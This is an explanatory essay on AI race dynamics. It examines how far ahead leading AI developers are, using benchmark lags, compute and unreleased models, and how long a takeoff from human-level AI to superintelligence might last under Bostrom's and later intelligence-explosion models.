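# Whether being first to human-level AI would decide who controls superintelligence

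## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as skilled people can. One of them will probably get there before the rest. AI at that level could then do much of the work of improving AI, and the resulting systems might be far more capable than any person. Whoever controlled such systems first could have a great deal of power over everyone else. This is one reason companies and governments talk about AI as a race, and it raises the question of how much being ahead matters.

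Suppose one developer reaches human-level AI three months before the next. If getting from there to superintelligence takes six months, the lead is half of that time and might be enough to decide who controls superintelligence. If it takes five years, the lead is a twentieth of that time and looks more like the gap between two product launches. These are only first impressions, and checking them requires some care in defining terms.

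### The terms

*Human-level AI* means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The *transition* is the period between the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence, and its speed is often called *takeoff speed*. Takeoff speed is separate from when the transition begins. Someone could think that human-level AI is forty years away and still expect superintelligence a month after it.

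The developer that is ahead is the *leader*, and any developer behind it is a *follower*. Either can be a country instead of a company. A *lead* is the clock time the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. A *capability gap* is the difference between what the leader's AI and the follower's AI can do at the same moment. The two are easy to confuse because they grow and shrink together while AI improves at a steady pace. But if AI starts to improve much faster, a follower who is still three months behind can lack progress that used to take years. A useful unit for the gap is therefore the *progress-year*, the amount of progress AI made in one year before anyone automated AI research.

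The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in the book *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough for complete world domination. The holder need not use it. A developer can have the best AI in the world, and make a fortune from it, without coming close to such an advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that all the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, if many different parties each controlled some of the copies. Grace thought control of new technologies was usually divided in this way.

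### Why "human-level" is a band, and which part of it matters

The example is written as if human-level AI arrived on a particular day. It almost certainly won't, because AI systems are much better at some things than at others.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to handle this unevenness. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty. A system that beats the median person on all ten has some claim to be human-level. So does a system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, though it is far more capable. Even the second system might fall short of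 "skilled people" in the sense used here, since, as the paper acknowledges, no practical sample is likely to capture everything that humans can do.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, more radically, that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point and amounts to a sociological comparison. This seems right as an objection to using the phrase in a theorem. It matters less here, because "human-level" can still describe a band of ability with blurred edges, and someone judging a lead needs to know roughly how wide that band is.

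It may be wide. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) took a well-educated adult as its standard and scored AI models on ten domains borrowed from human intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models, since superseded, did well where knowledge counted but had critical deficits elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. This unevenness may persist at the top of the range. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally.

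This is a problem for the example, because the lead is three months and two careful observers could disagree by a year about when a developer reached human level. Two developers with different strengths could also cross parts of the band in different orders, so that each was "first" by some reasonable test.

The ability to do AI research matters more than the others, though. A system that could do everything a skilled person can except improve AI would be worth an enormous amount of money, but it would change the pace of AI progress less than a system that could do AI research and little else. As Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of ideas, writes code to test them and interprets the results, all on a computer, so automating the job doesn't require robots. Aschenbrenner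 thought it plausible that superintelligence would follow in less than a year once AI could do that job. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, likewise treats AI that can do the work of today's AI researchers as a potentially critical milestone.

There are also reasons to expect this ability early. Chan and colleagues note that AI research is mostly digital, that it has many clear measures of success, that automating it would give a company a large competitive edge, and that AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. They also cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision had already risen from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

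This threshold is also a band rather than a single moment, as the rise from 1% to 26% shows. Progress on the easy tasks doesn't show how long the hard ones will take; the same paper notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can do in hours or days. But this is still the right band to watch. If one developer is first to general human-level ability and another is first to automate AI research, the second has the lead that matters, because its progress speeds up first. "Three months ahead" in the example is best read as three months ahead in automating AI research.

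### Bostrom's argument from speed to a single winner

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could be set to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He gave the better-known version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

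Good's argument involves a single line of machines, each designing the next. Adding a second developer who starts a little later makes it an argument about rivals. Toby Ord (2026) states in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI that improves AI would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Bostrom had already worked out this connection over two chapters of *Superintelligence* (2014).

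The first of these, chapter 4, asks how long the transition would take. Bostrom distinguished three speeds.

| Takeoff | Length of the transition | Projects in transition at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost certainly one |
| Moderate | Months or years | One or several |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Very probably several |

Bostrom's endpoints were further apart than the ones defined above. His transition began when a machine matched a representative adult, a lower standard than matching skilled people, and ended with an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. A transition that lasts six months by the definitions used here would therefore last somewhat longer by Bostrom's, but not by enough to matter for what follows.

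Bostrom expected progress from human-level AI to superintelligence to be fast or moderate, but did not rule out slow progress. Once machines reached human level, the effort going into AI would rise, first because people would put in more money and talent and then because the machines would do the work themselves. The difficulty of further improvement would probably not rise to match. Much of this argument depends on what Bostrom called the *crossover*, the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Grace's post on this chapter, illustrates how far below that point an ordinary product is. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its time and the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. Grace broke Bostrom's argument into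 ten steps and did not think it held. The step that looked most doubtful was the one from human level to the crossover, which requires either that progress is already explosive or that the crossover is close. Models of this kind of feedback have improved a lot since 2014, and the estimate of speed depends on them.

Chapter 5 considers whether one project would dominate by comparing how long the transition takes with how far the leading project is ahead of the runner-up. Bostrom estimates that in past races for strategically important technologies, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. If the transition takes days, the first project will finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it at the same time, and although all of them will become enormously capable, none will get far enough ahead to dominate. If it takes months or years,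 either outcome is possible.

Bostrom added that two projects can be in the transition together and still finish very far apart, which matters more for the example than the three classes do. A transition might take nine months to reach the crossover and three more, at a much faster pace, to reach superintelligence. If the leader starts six months ahead, then when it finishes, the follower is only six months in and still three months short of its own crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to make it permanent by disabling the competition.

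Halving every number in that case gives the six-month version of the example, so on Bostrom's reasoning a three-month lead could well be decisive there. But the result depends heavily on how Bostrom divided up the year. If the crossover in the one-year example came at three months instead of nine, then by the time the leader finished, the follower would have been past its own crossover for three months and would be improving quickly too. The argument requires the last stretch, from the crossover to superintelligence, to be shorter than the lead. A five-year transition could in principle meet that condition, if progress were slow for four years and ten months and then very fast. The total length of the transition is therefore only a rough guide to what a lead is worth.

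The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a contribution to Grace's post. New technologies usually spread, because a technology is worth more the more widely people use it, so its inventors sell or license it. A small group with a clever invention also still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, so it can win outright only if its technical advantage makes up for its small size. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

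The number is out of date because it depends on the size of the team. By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump, and Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are now deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. The objection itself is less dated. It says that anyone who expects a single winner must explain why AI would not spread as other technologies have. In the discussion under the post, Christiano granted Bostrom that a sudden enough leap in AI capability would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, especially if few people foresaw it. Short of that, Christiano saw little reason to think AI exceptional. So the two disagreed mainly about how likely a very fast change is, and hardly at all about what would follow from one.

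The middle of the table covers moderate takeoffs, for which Bostrom said the outcome could go either way. A moderate takeoff could last six months or five years, a tenfold difference, so someone with a three-month lead would learn almost nothing about whether that lead was enough from knowing that the takeoff will be moderate.

A fuller answer requires measuring how far ahead the leader is, estimating how long the transition would last, and working out how large a gap in capability that lead in time would produce. It also has to account for what followers can copy, buy or steal and, if the transition takes years, how economic gains can add to a lead. The next questions are how large a gap would let the leader overpower its rivals, and who inside the leading company or country would wield that power.

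## Measuring how far ahead the leader is

Someone would have to estimate the three-month lead in the example, because a lead depends on how fast the follower will move from here and can't be observed directly. People can observe how long ago the leader was where the follower is today, which analysts usually call the follower's *lag*. The lead equals the lag if the follower goes through the same stages at the same pace as the leader did, and is longer if the follower is slower.

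### Dates of matching scores

The most common method is to compare the dates on which two developers reached the same test score. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka used a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open-weight model became available for download. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

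When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. Over the next 29 days it grew to 93, because this kind of lag always grows by a day each day until the follower releases something new. "Three months behind" therefore partly reflects the timing of releases. Lags measured at launch are easier to compare: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

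Other estimates from general tests are close to these. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, using data from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one could.

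These estimates could agree because they share the same errors. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. This is probably because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and followers gain more from this than leaders do. Estimates based on public tests may therefore understate the lag by several months.

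The choice of tests can even change who is ahead. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But Artificial Analysis, which had no model of its own to promote, ranked Kimi behind Sol.

Tests also become less useful once every strong model scores near the maximum, because a large difference in ability then produces almost no difference in score. Epoch's tests on the video game Slay the Spire, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, are an example. The best models all win more than 90% of their runs at base difficulty, but at the hardest difficulty two OpenAI models win 20% and 17% of theirs and the other models win almost none. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, handles the problem by dividing the history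 of language models into eras and comparing models on the tests that mattered in each. That works well for past models, but the right tests for the newest ones may not exist yet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research, which are the most important ones here, are getting harder to measure.

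### One follower, several lags

Even perfect tests would not give a single number for the lead, because a follower can be close behind in one field and far behind in another. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used a version of Epoch's index restricted to cybersecurity. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Some of the scores came from only a few tests.

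The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached similar figures with its own evaluations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then tested Kimi on three simulated networks, where it did about as well as a model Anthropic had released in June. By that comparison, Kimi was about five months behind when its weights came out. Raschka's general index put Kimi two months behind on the same day.

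The size of the lag in AI research is less clear. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as data analysis and research design. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, and the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Eleven tasks with one attempt each is a small sample, but the results fit the suspicion that followers are further behind in real work than on benchmarks.

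### The top companies, and the two countries

The gaps among the leading closed developers are smaller. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. If 8 points correspond to about four months, or about 2 points a month, Google was about six weeks behind. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. By the same conversion, that put OpenAI about two and a half months behind.

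That conversion is rough. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, note that Fable 5.2 scored above the existing trend, and if the whole field is speeding up, 5 points take less than two and a half months to gain. The scores also contain some noise. Astra and Opus 5.5 tied, but under Epoch's new method Astra has a 72% chance of being the more capable of the two. It has a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored 3 points lower. So a gap of 3 points is probably real, at least on these tests.

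A larger problem is that scores jump when companies release new models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and Argon scored 9 points more in mid-October. Those 9 points correspond to four and a half months' worth of research, but Google did not do that much in six weeks. Each company tends to look strongest just after its own release, so an average over a whole release cycle is a better guide than the latest ranking.

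The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is a usable first estimate of how far China is behind the United States. That lag is two to three months on the general index and four to seven months in cybersecurity. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei's estimate should be treated with caution because he runs one of the competing companies, but he also knows what Anthropic has not released, which outside testers do not. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), said the gap might be widening, despite having an interest in the opposite conclusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found no clear change in the gap as of April.

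### Computing power

Chips are easier to count than abilities, so some people measure the lead by computing power, or compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch finds that 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide is doubling every nine months. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute grew at that rate, it would need about 3.3 doublings, or two and a half years, to reach the leader's present level. Yet the measured lag in ability is a matter of months. Followers evidently get more ability out of each chip than leaders did, partly by copying. Outsiders may also misjudge how much compute a model took. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that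 people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models.

So compute is a poor measure of today's lead. It may be a better guide to how the lead will change, since a developer with more chips can run more copies of its best AI to do research. Epoch expects this advantage to matter much more within a few years. The advantage could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

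### Dates of matching results

One can also measure a lead by comparing when developers achieved the same difficult thing, instead of comparing their scores. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers had their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. These gaps show how long it takes to repeat something that others have already shown to be possible, which is usually easier than doing it first.

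On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, with no visible delay between them. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. It says roughly that the permanent of a matrix takes far too many additions and multiplications to compute efficiently. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson covered both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Each proof has a version that the program Lean can check, so there is no doubt that both companies succeeded.

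The shared date is the date of publication, so it doesn't show that the lead was zero. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish within hours of a rival, because by the next week it would look like an imitator. OpenAI could have finished weeks before Anthropic or that same morning. The date does establish that both companies had AI able to do this by November 23. It is also weak evidence that neither was far ahead, since holding back a famous result for a year means risking that someone else will publish it first.

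The case is even weaker evidence of parity in general. Two systems can both prove a result even if one needed a hundred times more attempts or far more human help. The case also concerns only one problem in mathematics, a field in which AI is unusually strong. And it is subject to selection, because people notice two proofs on one day more than a problem that one company solved and another tried without success. Estimating a lead from results would require a list of problems, chosen in advance, that both developers had attempted, with the date of each success, the resources it took, and a record of the failures.

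### What developers keep to themselves

All these methods depend on what developers choose to disclose, and developers often keep their best models private. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026) disclosed an unusual amount of Anthropic's internal data. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 picked out three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, dating from August, September and November (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes data that include an unreleased OpenAI model.

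A hidden model does not automatically lengthen the lead, because followers have hidden models as well. What counts is the difference between the two delays:

internal lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Suppose the public lag is three months, the leader holds its models back for four months and the follower holds its own back for one. The internal lag is then six months. If the follower holds its models back longer than the leader does, the internal lag is shorter than the public one. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. Raschka's 64 days run to the November date, so they include some weeks when Moonshot already had a working product.

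In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests comparing developers by pretraining loss, an internal measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures while acknowledging that they show competitors where the company stands. But loss has serious problems as a measure of a lead. Each company measures it on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their values, as the Japanese site oaoage explains in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss also misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index against 149 for o3.

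The amount of time that a given difference in loss represents also changes. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A difference of 0.01 represents five and a half months of progress at the old rate and about three weeks at the new one.

Tracking the share of AI research that AI does itself over time would be more useful for judging who will control superintelligence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share. If rivals measured and reported it in the same way, outsiders could compare when each company passed 26%, the figure Anthropic reached in August, and see how far ahead the leader was. For now, the most revealing evidence stays inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October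 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

### How long leads usually are

Past technology races offer a check on these estimates. Bostrom's figure of a few months to a few years, which Grace repeats in her summary, comes with a table of races in nuclear weapons, missiles and spaceflight. The gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in five such races give an idea of how much leads vary.

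| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Thermonuclear device | US, November 1952 | USSR, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | USSR, April 1961 | US, February 1962 | 10 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, about 1975 | 5 years |

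Even here, the gap depends on what counts as a match. The Soviet device of 1953 was much less powerful than the American one and used a different design. The Soviets did not test a comparable two-stage bomb until November 1955, so by that standard the gap was three years instead of nine months. If suborbital flights count, the United States put a person in space three weeks after Yuri Gagarin's flight.

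Five races between the same two countries are a small sample, but they suggest that a determined, well-funded rival usually catches up within five years and often within one. Many longer leads come from a lack of competition. The United States put people on the Moon in 1969 and no other country has done so since, mainly because none wanted to badly enough. America's long lead in stealth aircraft is partly due to rivals spending their money on other things. Google's search engine is a better example of a long lead that lasted despite competition. Several rich companies and two governments are trying hard in AI, so a lead of three years would be unusual. The lags measured in 2026 are at the short end of the historical range.

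### Stating a lead as a range

Someone who has to put a number on a lead could go about it like this:

1. Name the two developers, the date and the ability. For this question the ability should be AI research, or the nearest thing to it that has decent tests.
2. Collect lags from several kinds of test, including private ones, and measure them at the follower's releases. The shortest and longest give the public range.
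3. Compare that range with the dates of matching results and with past races. If it is far out of line with them, look for a reason before believing it.
4. Estimate both developers' release delays and report the difference separately as the hidden lead, which can be negative.
5. Ask whether the follower can keep up the leader's pace. If not, the lead is longer than the lag.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's public lead over Moonshot is about two to seven months, and private benchmark results point to the upper half of that range. The hidden lead depends on how long each company holds models back before release, which is mostly guesswork. Anthropic had a clearly better model in November than the one it was selling, and had held another back since August, so its delay could be anything from a few weeks to four months. Moonshot's delay is at least a few weeks. A fair estimate is "two to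 seven months in public, plus perhaps zero to three hidden", with the two figures kept separate so that the guess isn't mistaken for a measurement.

Public evidence puts Anthropic somewhere between level with OpenAI and about two and a half months ahead. Both companies also have unreleased models, which could change the gap in either direction, so it isn't certain which company is ahead. The three-month lead in the example would be large between these two companies, but ordinary between an American company and its closest Chinese follower.

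## Estimating how long the transition would last

Nobody has seen AI go from human level to superintelligence, so there are no past cases to consult, as there are for leads. Researchers instead model how AI would speed up AI research, then compare the results with what is already happening inside AI companies. They disagree mainly about whether progress would keep getting faster once AI did the research, or would speed up once and then slow down.

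### How AI would improve AI

The fastest route is through software, which here means everything about an AI system except its chips: the design of the model, the training methods, the data and the tools around it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how this would work in a company whose AI can do all of its research:

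1. The company finishes training a model. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the same chips can run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and soon probably millions.
2. The copies do AI research. They think of improvements, write the code and run experiments.
3. The improvements let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones.
4. The larger or better workforce starts the next round.

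If progress keeps accelerating in this way on a roughly fixed stock of chips, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*.

Progress jumps when AI first takes over the research, because there are suddenly many more researchers. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software had been doubling about every six months, and that the jump might cut the doubling time to a month or two. After that, the pace depends on how fast the workforce keeps growing and how fast improvements get harder to find, since researchers make the easy ones first.

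Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and if that pattern continues, the doublings keep getting shorter.

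The parameter *r* captures the difference. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. If r is above 1, the research needed less than doubles, and the next doubling comes sooner. In general:

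length of the next doubling = length of this doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

This ignores the fact that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.5. The doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.84, 3.07 months and so on. However many there are, they add up to less than 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months. The first ten take almost 27 months and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The next ten increase its efficiency about a thousandfold again in less than three months.

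The table shows how much the length of the transition depends on r. It assumes that the first doubling takes one month, which is within the range Eth and Davidson estimate for the period just after automation.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months | 14 years |
| 1 | Same length | 10 months | 20 months |
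| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 4.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

In practice r would not stay constant. Software can't improve forever on the same chips, so r must eventually fall below 1. The bottom rows are realistic only if the limit on software improvement is very far away.

### The evidence on r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, from what human researchers have achieved. If the research effort in a field grew by 10% a year and software efficiency by 20%, r was about 2. Eth and Davidson took most of their estimates from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of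 logic problem.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures. Measures of efficiency miss improvements that let AI do entirely new things and much of what developers add after the main training run. Allowing for both, they put r at about 1 to 4. But researchers made all these gains while their computing power was growing, which it would not do in a purely software explosion. Correcting for that lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2. So the evidence does not settle whether r is above 1, and the corrections, which matter as much as the data, are largely guesswork.

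Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start instead from how much AI already helps with research. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the feedback was still too weak in September 2026 to cause such acceleration, though it was getting stronger. This is compatible with an r above 1, because r describes what would happen once AI did all the research.

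### How much progress could fit into a year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turned these considerations into a forecast. Their model has three main inputs: the initial speed-up in software progress, the value of r at that point, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8; an r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2; and room for software to improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. They then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

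| Progress at the old pace | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The left-hand column is in effect measured in progress-years. Nobody knows how many progress-years separate human-level AI from superintelligence, which we would need to know to estimate the length of a transition. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what six progress-years would bring. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems as good at research as top human experts might end up with 30 million. Each would think four times as fast as before and be further above the top experts than the top experts are above the median one. On this estimate, six progress-years seem to be enough to reach superintelligence, at least in research.

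If superintelligence is about six progress-years away, a six-month transition requires AI to progress at an average of twelve times the old pace. The table doesn't include that exact pace, but its figures imply a probability between 10% and 40%. A five-year transition requires an average of only 1.2 times the old pace. So anyone who expects a five-year transition has to think either that automating AI research would hardly speed up overall progress, or that superintelligence is much more than six progress-years away.

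Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The model leaves out growth in computing power, which would make progress faster, and pauses for safety testing or legal review, which would make it slower. It also starts only when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally good AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The first AI to match human researchers might be much more expensive to run, in which case the model also leaves out the part of the transition spent making it cheaper.

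### When software is not enough

AI could also improve the chips it runs on. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops and gives rough estimates for each.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates progress | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves models and training | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | A trillionfold |
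| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Adapting factories and printing chips: many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, with robots | Building factories: years | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

The first loop alone could produce a software intelligence explosion. If progress also needs better chips, Forethought calls the result an *AI-technology* intelligence explosion, and if it needs more factories as well, a *full-stack* one. The estimated chance of acceleration is 50% with software alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% with all three. Adding production raises the estimate partly because robots that can build factories can also build more robots, so doubling their number roughly doubles what they can make.

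All three loops can run at once, so adding one doesn't slow down the others. The transition gets longer when the faster loops are too weak to reach superintelligence by themselves and progress has to wait for the slower ones. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, after which progress depends on chips. By the estimate above, a thousandfold gain is three progress-years, or half of what is needed. Getting the other half might add a year or two if better chips were enough, and would add several years if it took new factories. This is probably the most natural way to get a five-year transition.

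### Reasons to expect a longer transition

A company with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips doesn't, most of the researchers will be waiting to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

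Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. A larger workforce can plan experiments more carefully, catch bugs beforehand and stop a test as soon as the answer is clear. AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by only 40%. These replies were sensible, but all of them were guesses about a situation that no laboratory had been in.

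Small tests are less useful if the best ideas only work at large scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reviewed the history of language models and tried several improvements on a small one. Three that help at any scale together cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale but does little for small models. Josephson estimates that ideas that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of gains so far. Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though fewer developers were doing the largest training runs. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is large by the standards of a few years ago.

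That answer supports the view that large-scale computing matters, but it also means that a leading company already has enough chips to discover many scale-dependent ideas. A fixed stock of chips would rule out only the ideas that need more chips than that. Josephson's tests also leave out reinforcement learning and other work done after the main training run, which have produced much of the recent progress. The argument is a good reason to lower r, but not to set it near zero.

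AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If AI repeatedly halves the cost of one of two necessary steps, the other step soon accounts for nearly all of the cost, and progress stalls until AI can improve that step as well. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts followed by slower periods. They add that AI could become extremely good at designing algorithms without improving nearly as fast at work where results are hard to check. Superintelligence has to exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains, so a company could have superhuman AI researchers for years before it had superintelligence.

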